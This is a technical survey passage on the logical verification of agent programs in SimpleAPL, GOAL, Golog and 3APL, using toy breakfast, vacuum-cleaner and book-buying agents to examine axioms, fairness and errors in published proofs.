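The alternating strategies also restrict when a plan can take a step. Let *norules* be the formula that no rule is applicable, meaning that for each i either *startᵢ* is true or the goal or belief condition of rᵢ is false. The table summarises the conditions for a rule that is applicable and a plan that has not failed:

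| | (as) | (am) |
|---|---|---|
| A rule can fire if | some step flag is true, or every plan under way has failed | every plan under way has taken its step or failed |
| Plan i can take a step if | no step flag is true, or *norules* is true | *stepᵢ* is false; or every plan under way has taken its step or failed, and *norules* is true |
| The step | sets *stepᵢ* | sets *stepᵢ*, or, if it begins a new round without a new rule, clears the other plans' step flags |
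| Firing a rule | clears all step flags | clears all step flags |

For (as), one axiom does most of the work:

(step₁ ∨ … ∨ stepₙ) ∧ ¬failᵢ ∧ ¬norules → [uᵢ]⊥,

where uᵢ is any action or test of plan i. If some plan has taken a step and a rule is waiting, no plan can take another step. Suppose the breakfast agent has applied r1 and checked the weather. Now *step₁* is true and r2 is applicable, so *take_umbrella* is impossible and the agent has to apply r2, which clears the flag.

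(as) and (am) differ in what the agent may do after taking the umbrella. Under (as), it may immediately take another step of the same plan and walk to work, because no rule is left to apply. Under (am), the work plan has to wait, because *step₁* is true and the breakfast plan has not had its turn.

Leask and Logan use the same device in the programming language meta-APL, where a developer writes the deliberation strategy as rules that can read and set flags on each plan, including *stepped* and *failed*. They use such rules to program (ni), (as), (am) and an adaptive strategy that avoids interference between plans. In most agent languages, a developer who wants a different strategy has to reprogram the interpreter.

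### What the theorems state

Let Ax(Λ, s) be the axioms for the program Λ under the strategy s, and M(Λ, s) the models that satisfy the matching conditions. Alechina and colleagues state two theorems for each of the four strategies:

1. Ax(Λ, s) is sound and weakly complete for M(Λ, s).
2. The agent can get from its initial configuration to a configuration c exactly when some path described by ξ(Λ) leads from the matching state to a state that matches c.

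The completeness proof follows the construction described in the third section, with the flags added to the closure. A new step checks that the constructed model respects the strategy, one condition at a time, using one or two axioms for each.

The correspondence proof shows that whenever a path in the model takes a transition, a run of the program can take the matching one. This holds because the path so far determines which plans the agent has adopted and how far it has got with each. For example, if the next label is *walk_work₁*, the path must already contain δ₁ and the earlier steps of that plan, so *walk_work* is next in the agent's plan base.

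The second theorem requires c to have an empty plan base, because every path through ξ(Λ) ends with all its plans closed. The journal version has this condition in a lemma but leaves it out of the theorem, while the 2008 short paper includes it. Alechina and colleagues write out both proofs for (i) and describe those for the other strategies as similar. Their logics are decidable, but the bound they give on the complexity of checking a property is triple exponential in the size of the program, as a later section explains.

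### Which strategy guarantees both goals?

Alechina and colleagues conclude that the agent is guaranteed to achieve both goals under (am) and under none of the other three strategies. They express the guarantee as

init ∧ B home ∧ B raining ∧ G breakfast ∧ G work → ⟨[ξ(Λ)]⟩(B breakfast ∧ B work),

where *init* means that all flags are false. The conclusion is right, but the formula is false, as the second section mentioned. The counterexample is the path

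δ₂; eat_breakfast₂; e₂.

At the start no plan is under way, so r2 can fire. The breakfast plan has not taken a step, so the agent can eat. Then e₂ clears the flags. This path belongs to B2⁺, which is part of ξ(Λ), and ends with the agent still at home. *B work* is false there, so the box half of the formula is false.

The remedy is to ask about the agent's goals only when no rule is applicable:

init ∧ B home ∧ B raining ∧ G breakfast ∧ G work → [ξ(Λ)](norules → B breakfast ∧ B work).

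To check this for (am), suppose first that the agent begins with r1:

| Last step | Flags that are true | What the agent can do next |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | start₁ | check the weather |
| rain? | start₁, step₁ | apply r2 |
| r2 | start₁, start₂ | take_umbrella or eat_breakfast |
| take_umbrella and eat_breakfast, in either order | start₁, step₁, start₂, step₂ | walk_work |

The agent cannot leave before it has eaten, because the work plan has two steps left when r2 fires and only one of them runs before the breakfast plan does. (The table omits e₂, which can occur at any time after *eat_breakfast* without changing the outcome.) If the agent begins with r2, it eats in the first cycle. A completed run may end there, but r1 is still applicable, so *norules* is false and the formula holds vacuously. If the run continues, the agent applies r1 and walks to work. The new formula is therefore true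 under (am).

It is false under the other strategies. Under (i) and (ni), the agent can apply r1, check the weather, take its umbrella and walk to work. No rule applies after that, and the agent has not eaten. Under (as), the run in the table of strategies is a counterexample. The corresponding path is

δ₁; t₁(raining); δ₂; take_umbrella₁; walk_work₁; e₁; eat_breakfast₂; e₂,

in which *eat_breakfast₂* only sets the fail flag. The path that Alechina and colleagues print for (as) is not possible under that strategy, because the agent takes its umbrella before it applies r2, although r2 is applicable and the work plan has just taken a step. Swapping the two repairs it. The restricted formula thus separates (am) from the other three strategies, as the original was meant to.

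Since this is a box formula, we must also prove that the agent stops. Under (am), each rule fires exactly once, no plan contains a loop, and no action fails. The agent therefore stops after both plans, at which point it is at work and has had breakfast.

### A margin of one step

The guarantee depends on the length of the work plan. Suppose the agent takes its umbrella whatever the weather, so the plan is *take_umbrella; walk_work*. Under (am), the agent can apply r1 and take the umbrella in the first cycle. In the second cycle, it applies r2 and executes one step of each plan, in either order. If it walks to work first, *eat_breakfast* fails.

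So in the original program, the agent gets its breakfast because checking the weather takes a step. Alechina and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a test counts as a step. It does in their sample runs and model conditions, but they describe (am) as executing "a single basic action from each of the agent's current plans", and they count only belief updates when they define which flags match which configurations. An interpreter that checks the weather and takes the umbrella in the same step fits that description, and it would let the agent leave without breakfast.

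The failure under (as), however, comes from the free choice of plan. In Jason's version, plans take strict turns, so the work plan can take at most one step between when the agent adopts the breakfast plan and when it eats. That step is *take_umbrella*, so this agent would also achieve both goals. A developer who relies on a result like this needs to know more about how the interpreter schedules plans than the strategy's name conveys.

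### Errors in the printed axioms

The axioms for the alternating strategies contain several misprints. Each strategy should have an axiom that lists everything that stops a rule from firing. Under (as), the model condition (C14) allows rᵢ to fire only if *startᵢ* is false, but the axiom (A18) omits *startᵢ*. Under (am), the condition (C22) also requires *startᵢ* to be false, but the axiom (A27) has ¬*startᵢ* where it needs *startᵢ*, so as printed it prevents a rule from firing when its plan has *not* started.

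The first slip makes the axiom system incomplete. The formula startᵢ → [δᵢ]⊥ is valid in the models for (as) but cannot be derived, because the printed axioms do not prevent an agent from adopting a second copy of a plan that is under way. This does not affect proofs about whole programs, because in ξ(Λ) a rule can fire again only after its bookkeeping action eᵢ has cleared the flag.

The second slip makes the breakfast agent's starting state contradictory in the system as printed. In that state, r2 is applicable and *start₂* is false, so axiom A26 implies that r2 can fire, while the misprinted axiom implies that it cannot. Every formula about the state is therefore derivable, including the false guarantee above, which Alechina and colleagues call derivable, and its negation.

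Correcting this sign is not enough, because two further slips have the same effect:

- The axiom for eᵢ (A4) states that the action clears all three flags and preserves every formula Φ that contains neither *startᵢ* nor *failᵢ*. It should exclude *stepᵢ* as well. With Φ = stepᵢ, the flag would have to be both true and false after eᵢ, which is always possible, so ¬stepᵢ is derivable. But by the other axioms for (as) and (am), the agent's first step makes the flag true.
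- Under (am), the conditions for a plan's first step in a round and for a further step when no rule applies should exclude each other. For tests and failed actions (A22 and A24), the second case lacks the requirement that *stepᵢ* is true, so both cases apply to a plan that is not under way. After the test, *stepᵢ* would have to be true by one axiom and could remain false by the other. The model conditions have the same omission. As printed, no model contains the state in which the agent is at work, it is raining, and all flags are false.

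Taken literally, the soundness theorems for (as) and (am) are false. The errors are slips in writing down the intended system, which is clear from other passages. The completeness proof lists all three flags when it uses the axiom for eᵢ, the axiom for successful actions under (am) includes *stepᵢ*, and the 2008 short paper by Alechina and colleagues has the correct start flag for both of its strategies. With these corrections, each axiom agrees with the strategy it describes. All four systems also need the two repairs from the third section, which are frame axioms without program expressions and axioms for what an action does to goals. Without the goal axioms, for example, the valid statement that walking to work does not create the goal *home* cannot be derived.

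The correspondence theorem for (as) has a deeper problem, which correcting the axioms does not solve. Give the agent the further goal *groceries* and these rules:

```
{-groceries}  order_groceries  {groceries}

r1: work      <- home               | take_umbrella; walk_work
r2: breakfast <- home               | eat_breakfast
r3: groceries <- home and breakfast | order_groceries
```

As soon as the agent has eaten, r3 is applicable. Under (as) it has to adopt that plan before it can leave. Even if it applies r1 first, it has time only to take its umbrella before the next cycle, when r3 is the only rule left. It can order groceries from anywhere, so every completed run that includes both breakfast and work also includes the order. But the models contain the path

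δ₁; take_umbrella₁; δ₂; eat_breakfast₂; e₂; walk_work₁; e₁.

After the meal, *step₂* is true, which should force the agent to apply r3. But e₂ clears the flag, so the cycle continues in the model as if no plan had taken a step, and the agent walks to work. It is no longer at home, so r3 never applies. No run of the program matches this path. In the program, an agent that has had breakfast and reached work has also ordered groceries, but this path makes that property false in the models.

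If eᵢ does not change the step flag under (as), this path disappears. A full repair would also have to make eᵢ come immediately after the last action of its plan. At present ξ(Λ) lets other plans take steps in between, and meanwhile *startᵢ* still blocks a rule that the interpreter could already apply again. Neither problem arises in the breakfast program, because it has only two rules and neither can fire twice.

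## How are properties proved for agents that never stop?

The SimpleAPL logics describe completed runs, so they cannot express that an agent will eventually do something when there is no limit on how long it may take. That requires a logic of infinite traces. The GOAL language has such a logic. De Boer and colleagues designed GOAL so that programs and proofs would share one semantics, and its proofs rarely need to mention traces. One can prove that an agent eventually reaches its goal by checking what each of its actions does and making a single assumption about the scheduler. This approach comes from UNITY, a language and logic for parallel programs that Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra published in 1988.

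### Programs without plans

A GOAL agent has a belief base Σ and a goal base Γ, which together form its mental state, but no plan base. Both bases contain formulas of propositional logic, whereas SimpleAPL allows only single propositions and their negations. *Bφ* is true if Σ entails φ, so the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If Σ entails neither *clean2* nor ¬*clean2*, the agent has no opinion about whether room 2 is clean, which is impossible under SimpleAPL's closed-world assumption.

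*Gφ* is true if φ is in Γ. Every goal must be consistent and not yet believed. Whatever follows from a goal is also a goal, unless the agent already believes it. For example, a vacuum cleaner with a charged battery and the goal *clean1 ∧ battery* also has the goal *clean1*, but not the goal *battery*. Separate goals do not combine into a larger one, because, as in SimpleAPL, they don't all have to be true together.

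The program is a set of conditional actions of the form χ → do(a), such as

G clean1 ∧ B room1 → do(suck).

The agent can execute this only if the condition χ is true and the action a is enabled, which for *suck* means the battery is charged. Besides actions that change its beliefs, an agent has *adopt(φ)*, which adds a goal, and *drop(φ)*, which removes every goal that entails φ. Unless they use *drop*, GOAL agents are blindly committed, meaning they give up a goal only when they believe they have achieved it.

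A scheduler picks one conditional action after another. If the agent cannot execute the chosen action, nothing changes and the scheduler picks again. This produces an infinite trace s₀, b₀, s₁, b₁, …, where each sᵢ is a mental state and each bᵢ is the action picked in that state. A trace is fair if every conditional action of the program appears in it infinitely often. The meaning of a program is the set of all fair traces that begin in its initial mental state.

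In the previous section, each deliberation strategy needed its own axioms, but a property proved of a GOAL program holds under every fair scheduler, because the agent has no half-executed plans that a strategy could advance in different orders. However, the programmer must use the actions' conditions to enforce any necessary order, which is easy to get wrong.

### Hoare triples for actions

The triple {φ} a {ψ} makes two demands on every mental state in which φ is true:

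- If a is enabled, ψ is true after a.
- If a is not enabled, ψ is true in that same state.

The second requirement makes these triples stronger than box formulas. If the battery is flat and room 1 is dirty, the PDL formula [suck]B clean1 is vacuously true because *suck* has no runs. But the triple {¬B battery ∧ ¬B clean1} suck {B clean1} is false because the room is still dirty after a failed attempt to vacuum it.

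For a conditional action b, {φ} b {ψ} means that if φ is true at some point of one of the program's traces and the scheduler picks b there, ψ is true at the next point. One usually derives such a triple from a triple for the action inside b:

```
  {φ ∧ χ} a {ψ}      φ ∧ ¬χ → ψ
  ─────────────────────────────
  {φ}  χ → do(a)  {ψ}
```

The programmer supplies triples describing how each action affects the agent's beliefs, including frame axioms for the beliefs it leaves unchanged. Built-in rules give the effects on goals. The most important of these rules is {Gφ} a {Bφ ∨ Gφ}, which holds for every action except *drop*. It corresponds to Gp → [α](Gp ∨ Bp), one of the two formulas missing from the SimpleAPL axioms.

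### Unless, ensures and leads to

The formula "φ unless ψ" means that whenever φ is true, it stays true until ψ becomes true, or forever if ψ never does. This is a safety property, and to prove it one shows for every conditional action b of the program that

{φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ}.

This is enough because any trace that violates "φ unless ψ" has a point where φ ∧ ¬ψ is true, followed by a point where both φ and ψ are false. The action picked between those points violates its triple. De Boer and colleagues also prove the converse, so the temporal formula is true of the program exactly when all the triples are. If ψ is *false*, the formula means that once φ is true, it stays true. If φ is also true at the start, it is an invariant.

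"φ ensures ψ" adds that ψ does become true:

(φ unless ψ) ∧ (φ → ◇ψ).

It therefore combines a safety property with a liveness property. The proof needs the same triples as before and also, for at least one conditional action b,

{φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {ψ}.

Suppose that φ is true at some point and ψ is false from then on. By the "unless" part, φ ∧ ¬ψ stays true forever. Since the trace is fair, the scheduler eventually picks b, and by the triple ψ is true immediately after, which is a contradiction. This argument relies on the requirement that triples also hold for actions that are not enabled. If the agent could not execute b at some moment during the wait, picking b then would leave ψ false, and the triple would not hold. The triple therefore guarantees that b remains executable while the agent waits for ψ.

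Most goals take more than one action. "φ leads to ψ", written φ ↦ ψ, links several steps by three rules:

1. If φ ensures ψ, then φ ↦ ψ.
2. If φ ↦ χ and χ ↦ ψ, then φ ↦ ψ.
3. If φ₁ ↦ ψ, …, φₙ ↦ ψ, then φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φₙ ↦ ψ.

Induction on these rules shows that φ ↦ ψ implies φ → ◇ψ. The chain of steps plays the same role as the decreasing total in the termination argument for the vacuum cleaner.

### Why fairness matters

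Give a robot in room 1, with a charged battery and the goal *clean1*, just two conditional actions:

```
  G clean1 ∧ B room1  →  do(suck)
  B room1             →  do(beep)
```

Let φ be *B room1 ∧ B battery ∧ G clean1* and let ψ be *B clean1*. Beeping changes nothing, so it preserves φ, and vacuuming makes ψ true. Therefore φ ensures ψ. Without fairness this would be false, because the scheduler could pick *beep* every time.

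If we replace the second line with two patrolling actions, "move right if in room 1" and "move left if in room 2", the scheduler can repeat the sequence *moveR, suck, moveL* forever. This trace is fair because the scheduler picks every action infinitely often. But it always picks *suck* when the robot is in room 2 and cannot execute it, so room 1 stays dirty. In the attempted proof, the triple {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ} fails when b is the action for moving right.

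GOAL assumes only weak fairness, which guarantees that an action is eventually executed if it stays executable from some point on. Strong fairness would extend this guarantee to an action that keeps switching between executable and not executable. It would exclude this trace, but the scheduler would have to keep track of the opportunities each action has missed.

### Which parts are complete?

De Boer and colleagues write that they offer "a complete theory of agent programming", by which they mean that it includes both a programming language and a logic. Their completeness theorems in the logical sense cover only some layers of the system:

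| Layer | Result |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and goals | sound and complete |
| Whether an action is enabled | sound and complete, if this does not depend on the agent's beliefs |
| Hoare triples | sound and complete, if the triples for belief updates are already available |
| Unless | equivalent to a finite set of triples |
| Ensures, leads to | the rules are sound; no completeness theorem |

For beliefs and goals, five axioms suffice, together with propositional logic and the rule that agents believe all tautologies:

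| Axiom | Reading |
|---|---|
| B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | Beliefs are closed under implication. |
| ¬B false | Beliefs are consistent. |
| ¬G false | No goal is a contradiction. |
| Bφ → ¬Gφ | The agent has no goal that it believes it has achieved. |
| ¬Bψ → (Gφ → Gψ), if φ entails ψ | What follows from a goal is a goal, unless the agent believes it. |

The completeness proof extends a consistent formula to a maximal consistent set Δ and builds a mental state from it. The beliefs Σ contain every φ with *Bφ* in Δ, and the goals Γ contain every φ with *Gφ* in Δ. Because there are no loops to handle, maximal consistent sets can contain formulas from the whole language and don't have to be restricted to a finite closure, as they do for PDL.

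The theorem about Hoare triples is a form of relative completeness. Because the programmer defines the belief updates, de Boer and colleagues assume that the triples for these updates are complete. They then prove that the rules for *adopt*, *drop* and conditional actions are enough to derive every valid triple for actions. In the 2002 version of the paper, the definition of the Hoare system misprints the second premise of the rule for conditional actions as ψ ∧ ¬χ → φ instead of φ ∧ ¬χ → ψ. If φ is *true*, the misprinted premise is always valid. One could then derive that a robot is in room 2 after the scheduler picks "if in room 1 and the battery is charged, move right", even if the battery is flat and the robot doesn't move. An earlier table in the paper has the correct rule, and the completeness proof uses that version.

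An "unless" formula is equivalent to a set of Hoare triples interpreted over the mental states that the program can reach, whereas the Hoare system is complete for triples that are true in *all* mental states. Completeness for "unless" therefore does not follow from combining the two results. Suppose a robot sits in room 1 with a flat battery, and its only conditional action, b, is to charge if it is in room 2. It never charges, so "¬B battery unless false" is true of the program. But the triple {¬B battery} b {¬B battery} cannot be derived, because it fails for a robot in room 2. One first has to prove the invariant ¬B room2 and then add it to the precondition. The person writing the proof has to find such invariants.

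The rule for "ensures" can fail to apply even when the formula is true. Suppose a robot with a charged battery moves left if it is in room 2, and vacuums if it is in room 1 and that room is dirty. In every fair trace it keeps the goal *clean1* until room 1 is clean, so "G clean1 ensures B clean1" is true. But no single action cleans room 1 whichever room the robot is in, so the proof has to use "leads to", one room at a time. In *A verification logic for goal agents*, Hindriks later returned to the problem of finding a logic that fully characterises agent programs, and presented further results on representing GOAL agents in a logic.

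### An agent that buys books

The main example by de Boer and colleagues is an agent that buys two books online for its user, Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (T) and Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (I). Here is the program with shorter names, where each line stands for two conditional actions, one for each book:

```
go:      B(home ∨ cart) ∧ G bought(book)              →  do(go_to_shop)
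search:  B shop ∧ ¬B in_cart(book) ∧ G bought(book)   →  do(search(book))
put:     B page(book) ∧ G bought(book)                →  do(put_in_cart(book))
pay:     B in_cart(book) ∧ G bought(book)             →  do(pay_cart)
```

The propositions *home*, *shop*, *cart* and *page(book)* describe which web page the agent is on: the user's home page, the shop's main page, the list of books in the cart, or the page about a particular book. Putting a book in the cart opens the cart page. Paying is enabled only when the agent is on the cart page and the cart contains at least one book. It buys everything in the cart and returns the agent to the shop's main page.

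The proof shows that an agent on the home page with an empty cart and the goal *bought(T) ∧ bought(I)* eventually believes it has bought both books. It has seven "ensures" steps. The table shows the case in which the agent finds T first, and the other case is symmetrical. "T is secured" means that T is bought, or that it is in the cart and the agent has the goal of buying it.

| Step | From | To |
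|---|---|---|
| 1 | home page, empty cart | shop page, empty cart |
| 2 | shop page, empty cart | page about T or page about I |
| 3 | page about T, I not in cart | cart page, T in cart, I not in cart |
| 4 | T in cart, I not in cart | shop page, T secured, I not in cart |
| 5 | shop page, T secured, I not in cart | page about I, T secured |
| 6 | page about I, T secured | cart page, I in cart, T secured |
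| 7 | cart page, I in cart, T secured | both books bought |

De Boer and colleagues work out step 1 and leave the others to the reader. They first establish the invariant that the agent is never on two pages at once. So on the home page with an empty cart, the conditions for searching, putting a book in the cart and paying are all false, and those six actions change nothing. The two *go* actions take the agent to the shop page and, by the frame axioms, put nothing in the cart and buy nothing. The commitment rule then gives *B bought(T) ∨ G bought(T)* after the action, and since the agent has not bought T, it still has the goal. The same holds for I.

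Step 7 is false. On the cart page with both books in the cart, the agent can pay, but it can also execute *go*, because the condition for *go* includes the cart page. It is then on the shop page and has bought neither book, so the triple for *go* fails.

From there the agent can never act again. It cannot execute *go*, which requires the home page or the cart page. It cannot search, because both books are already in the cart. It cannot add a book to the cart because it is not on a book's page, and it cannot pay because it is not on the cart page. The scheduler can still pick every action infinitely often, so the trace is fair, and the program does not satisfy the correctness property.

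Even a very simple scheduler can cause this. Suppose it goes through the actions in the fixed order *go, pay, search, put*, trying T before I each time:

| Round | Actions executed | Page at the end | Books in cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go, search T, put T | cart | T |
| 2 | go, search I, put I | cart | T, I |
| 3 | go | shop | T, I |
| 4 onwards | none | shop | T, I |

The agent's turn to pay always comes just after it has left for the shop page. The same program buys T in the first round and I in the second if the order is *go, search, put, pay*. De Boer and colleagues rightly say that any weakly fair scheduling can be used to execute an agent once it is proved correct, but this agent is not correct.

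Adding ¬*B in_cart(book)* to the condition for *go* repairs the program, because the agent then leaves the cart page only to look for a book it does not have yet. With both books in the cart, or one in the cart and the other bought, the agent can then only pay, so step 7 holds. Step 4 also needs correcting, because it omits the condition that the agent is on the cart page. Without this condition, the agent might be on the page about I, where it can put I in the cart without passing through the shop page. Adding the condition does not break the chain, since step 3 ends on the cart page.

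A more obvious repair does not work under weak fairness. It would add a rule that takes the agent from the shop page back to the cart page when there is an unpaid book in the cart. The scheduler could then alternate between the two pages and pick *pay* only on the shop page, as it did with *suck* for the patrolling robot. Strong fairness would rule this out, because paying becomes possible again and again.

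### Checking the logic by machine

A proof assistant requires a proof of every triple, so it would not have accepted step 7. In 2021, Jensen began formalising GOAL's logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, following the 2007 journal version by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, *A verification framework for agent programming with declarative goals*. The first stage covered propositional logic, mental states and the axioms for beliefs and goals. Jensen's *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022) added actions, traces, Hoare triples and the temporal operators, bringing the formalisation to about 2,400 lines.

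Jensen proves that each proof system is sound and that the rules for "unless", "ensures" and "leads to" establish the temporal properties, but gives no completeness theorems. In the 2021 paper, Jensen explains that completeness is much harder to prove and not critical for this work, since soundness guarantees that every provable formula is valid.

The formal version differs from the 2002 text in several places:

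- **Goals.** Since every goal has infinitely many consequences, the original goal base has to be infinite. Jensen keeps a finite list and defines *Gφ* as true if the agent does not believe φ and some goal in the list entails φ.
- **Commitment.** In the original, the rule {Gφ} a {Bφ ∨ Gφ} excludes only the action *drop(φ)*. But dropping *battery* also removes the goal *clean1 ∧ battery*, so the rule as printed is unsound. Jensen's version excludes every *drop* action.
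- **Enabled actions.** The original has a rule for actions whose availability does not depend on beliefs, although the book-buying agent can search only on the shop page. Jensen's rule applies to an action only if it is possible in all mental states.

The new definition of goals also removes an inconsistency. When the vacuum cleaner with the goal *clean1 ∧ battery* vacuums room 1, it flattens its battery, so it should then have the goal *battery*. De Boer and colleagues intend this, and describe goals that return when the agent loses a belief. But in their formal definition an update only removes goals, so *battery* is missing from the new goal base, which breaks the requirement that consequences of goals be goals. With Jensen's definition, the vacuum cleaner gains the goal *battery* as soon as it stops believing that its battery is charged.

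The two versions handle *drop* differently, though. If this robot drops *battery*, it keeps the goal *clean1* in the original but loses it in Jensen's version, because the drop removes the only entry in the list that entailed *clean1*.

Jensen also requires a proof that the programmer's triples are consistent, meaning that some belief update function satisfies all of them. This guards against the problem in the SimpleAPL input files, where one mistyped axiom could have made the starting state contradictory. If a programmer describes an action wrongly but consistently, the check still passes, and the properties proved may not hold for the actual robot.

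The agent verified in the 2022 paper comes from Blocks World for Teams, a simulated environment where agents fetch blocks from rooms. It starts in the drop zone, goes to a room, moves next to a block, picks it up, returns to the drop zone and puts the block down. Jensen proves in five "leads to" steps that the agent eventually believes it has collected the block. The example takes about 1,100 lines, and Jensen describes writing such proofs by hand as tedious.

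This agent is much easier to verify than the book buyer because only one of its actions is executable in any state. Fairness is needed only to ensure that the scheduler eventually picks that action. The example shows that the method works from beginning to end, but it gives little idea of how much effort it would take to verify a program that can choose between several actions.

The Isabelle work also doesn't yet formalise the translation from program code to logic. Jensen's *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* describes such a translation for GOAL code and uses it to prove a property of a Blocks World agent by hand. An error in the translation would have the same effect as leaving the recharging rule out of ξ(Λ). *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022), which also works with GOAL, says the Isabelle version gives high confidence in the framework but can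 specify only a subset of GOAL programs. That version handles a single agent, propositional beliefs and a world that only the agent changes.

### Golog programs that run forever

Researchers who work on Golog, a robot programming language, prove properties of non-terminating programs differently. Golog is based on the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions and their effects, and it can quantify over objects, which GOAL's propositional logic cannot. *Non-terminating processes in the situation calculus* (De Giacomo, Ternovska and Reiter, 2019) presents an older approach, in which programs and their properties are formulas of second-order logic and people construct the proofs by hand. In *A Logic for Non-Terminating Golog Programs* (2008), Claßen and Lakemeyer instead proposed a logic that combines elements of dynamic logic and branching-time temporal logic and interprets a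 program as a set of possibly infinite action sequences. They adapted model-checking methods to verify properties automatically for part of this logic. These procedures may never terminate because Golog is so expressive, but *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs* shows that verification becomes decidable under suitable restrictions, including on the underlying logic.

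## Can the proofs cope with an agent that revises its own plans?

GOAL agents do not have plans, and a SimpleAPL agent can only finish a plan or drop it. The full 3APL language also lets an agent rewrite a plan that it has partly carried out. The programmer writes plan revision rules, each with one plan as its head and another as its body. If what remains of the agent's plan begins with the head, the agent may replace the head with the body. This lets a robot whose wheels slip try another way of reaching its charger. But with these rules, a plan can no longer be proved correct from proofs about its parts, as it could for the vacuum cleaner.

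### Why proof by structure fails

Put the vacuum cleaner in room 1 with a charged battery, and give it one plan and one revision rule:

```
Beliefs:  room1, battery
Plan:     moveR; suck
Rule:     moveR; suck  =>  suck
```

The rule does not apply to *moveR* alone or to *suck* alone, because neither contains the rule's whole head. Taken separately, the two actions therefore behave as before. Moving right takes the robot to room 2, and vacuuming there cleans that room, so [moveR][suck]B clean2 is true. But a robot that holds the whole plan may apply the rule before it moves and then vacuum room 1, so [moveR; suck]B clean2 is false. These two formulas are equivalent in PDL, and the proofs about SimpleAPL plans used that equivalence at every semicolon.

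Scott's induction rule, the standard way to reason about recursive procedures, doesn't carry over to plan revision rules, even though a revision rule, like a procedure call, replaces a name with a body. The induction rule allows one to assume a property of the calls inside a procedure's body, prove the property for the body, and conclude that it holds for the procedure. Van Riemsdijk, de Boer and Meyer (2005), in *Dynamic Logic for Plan Revision in Intelligent Agents*, explain that the assumption about a call is mostly useful in combination with facts about whatever comes after the call, and combining them requires the step that has just failed. They add that the induction rule is unsound for an agent with several revision rules, because the head of a revision rule can then have outcomes that the body lacks. In fact, one revision rule is enough to make it unsound. In the example, the body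 *suck* always leaves room 1 clean, but the robot may also execute the head as it stands and clean room 2.

### Counting revisions

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues instead use induction on the number of revisions. In their small version of 3APL, the agent has beliefs and a single plan but no goals, and its revision rules have no belief conditions. A plan is a sequence of basic actions and abstract plans. An abstract plan is a name that the agent can replace but not execute.

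Write [π|n]φ for "every run of π that finishes with at most n revisions ends in a state where φ is true". The bound selects runs and does not restrain the agent, so [π|3]φ leaves open what happens if the agent revises its plan four times. Besides propositional logic and the usual rules for boxes, the system has four axioms:

```
(1)  [π|−1]φ
(2)  [p|0]φ                                     p an abstract plan
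(3)  [ε|n]φ   ↔  φ                              ε the empty plan, n ≥ 0
(4)  [c;π|n]φ ↔  [c|0][π|n]φ
                 ∧ [π1|n−1]φ ∧ … ∧ [πk|n−1]φ    n ≥ 0
```

In axiom 4, π1 to πk are the plans that result from applying each applicable rule to c;π. The agent can either execute c, which leaves π and all n revisions, or apply a rule, which uses one revision up. A bound of −1 means that the agent has overspent, so there are no runs to consider. For the robot with its one rule, axioms 3 and 4 give

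[moveR; suck|1]B clean2 ↔ [moveR|0][suck|0]B clean2 ∧ [suck|0]B clean2.

In the starting state, the first part on the right is true and the second is false, so the whole formula is false, as it should be.

The completeness proof uses axiom 4 in the same way, from left to right. Every application either shortens a plan or lowers a bound, so the rewriting comes to an end, and every remaining bound is then 0. With no revisions allowed, plans obey the PDL law for sequences again:

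[π;π′|0]φ ↔ [π|0][π′|0]φ.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues then appeal to the completeness of PDL to conclude that, for every finite set of revision rules, the system is sound and complete for formulas with bounds.

The appeal to PDL leaves a gap. In PDL an action may have several possible outcomes, whereas in their definition an agent's action has at most one. The formula

¬[suck|0]¬B clean1 → [suck|0]B clean1,

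The semantics allows each action at most one outcome, so the formula "if vacuuming can leave room 1 clean, then it must" is valid. But all the axioms are also true of actions with several outcomes, for which this formula can be false, so it cannot be derived from them. Either adding the formula as an axiom scheme or allowing actions with several outcomes would make the argument work. A smaller problem is the use of *clean2* where SimpleAPL has *B clean2*. For an agent with no opinion about room 2, two clauses of the paper's definition then give different results for ¬*clean2*. Using B and the closed-world assumption avoids this.

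### Any number of revisions

A developer wants to know what the plan does however often the agent revises it. For this van Riemsdijk and colleagues add the box [π]φ without a bound, and one rule for deriving it:

```
  [π|0]φ    [π|1]φ    [π|2]φ    …
  ────────────────────────────────
                [π]φ
```

The rule has infinitely many premises, so any proof that uses it is infinite. Nobody can write such a proof out in full or give it to a proof checker. PDL does not need its own infinitary rule, but van Riemsdijk and colleagues offer no finite equivalent for plan revision, and they call their completeness result for the extended system theoretical.

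The result is also narrower than they state. Their argument is that if [π]φ is valid then so is each premise, and the bounded system can derive each premise. This covers a single unbounded box with a bounded formula behind it. It does not cover implications, and a starting situation has to appear as the left side of an implication. Even for an agent with no revision rules at all, one cannot derive

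[suck|0]B clean1 → [suck]B clean1,

although it is valid. To see this, reread [π]φ as "[π|n]φ is valid for every n". All the axioms and rules remain correct on this reading, but the implication fails for a robot in room 1 with a charged battery, because vacuuming does not clean room 1 in every model. At the least, a repair would let the infinitary rule work under an assumption, going from χ → [π|n]φ for every n to χ → [π]φ, and would add the axiom [π]φ → [π|n]φ.

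Sometimes a finite argument shows that all the premises have derivations. Take a robot that may replace one beep with two,

```
beep  =>  beep; beep
```

and suppose that after any beep it believes it has beeped. Then it should believe this after carrying out the plan *beep*, whatever revisions it makes on the way. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove a claim of this form by induction on n, with a good deal of rewriting. The argument is shorter if one proves it for every positive number of beeps at once. With n = 0 the plan ends in a beep, so the claim holds. With n + 1, axiom 4 splits a plan of k beeps into two cases. Either the robot beeps, leaving k − 1 beeps (a shorter plan, which a second induction on k covers), or it revises, leaving k + 1 beeps and only n revisions, which the induction on n covers.

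This induction takes place outside the logic, in ordinary mathematics. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues found it workable in their examples but "a fairly complicated undertaking", and they doubt that it applies in every case. Revision rules can produce plans with a complicated structure, for example:

```
trip  =>  forward; trip; back
trip  =>  forward; back
```

Under these rules, the robot takes any number of steps forward and then the same number back. No regular expression describes this set of action sequences, so no PDL program built from these actions by sequence, choice and repetition does either.

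### Revising only after a failure

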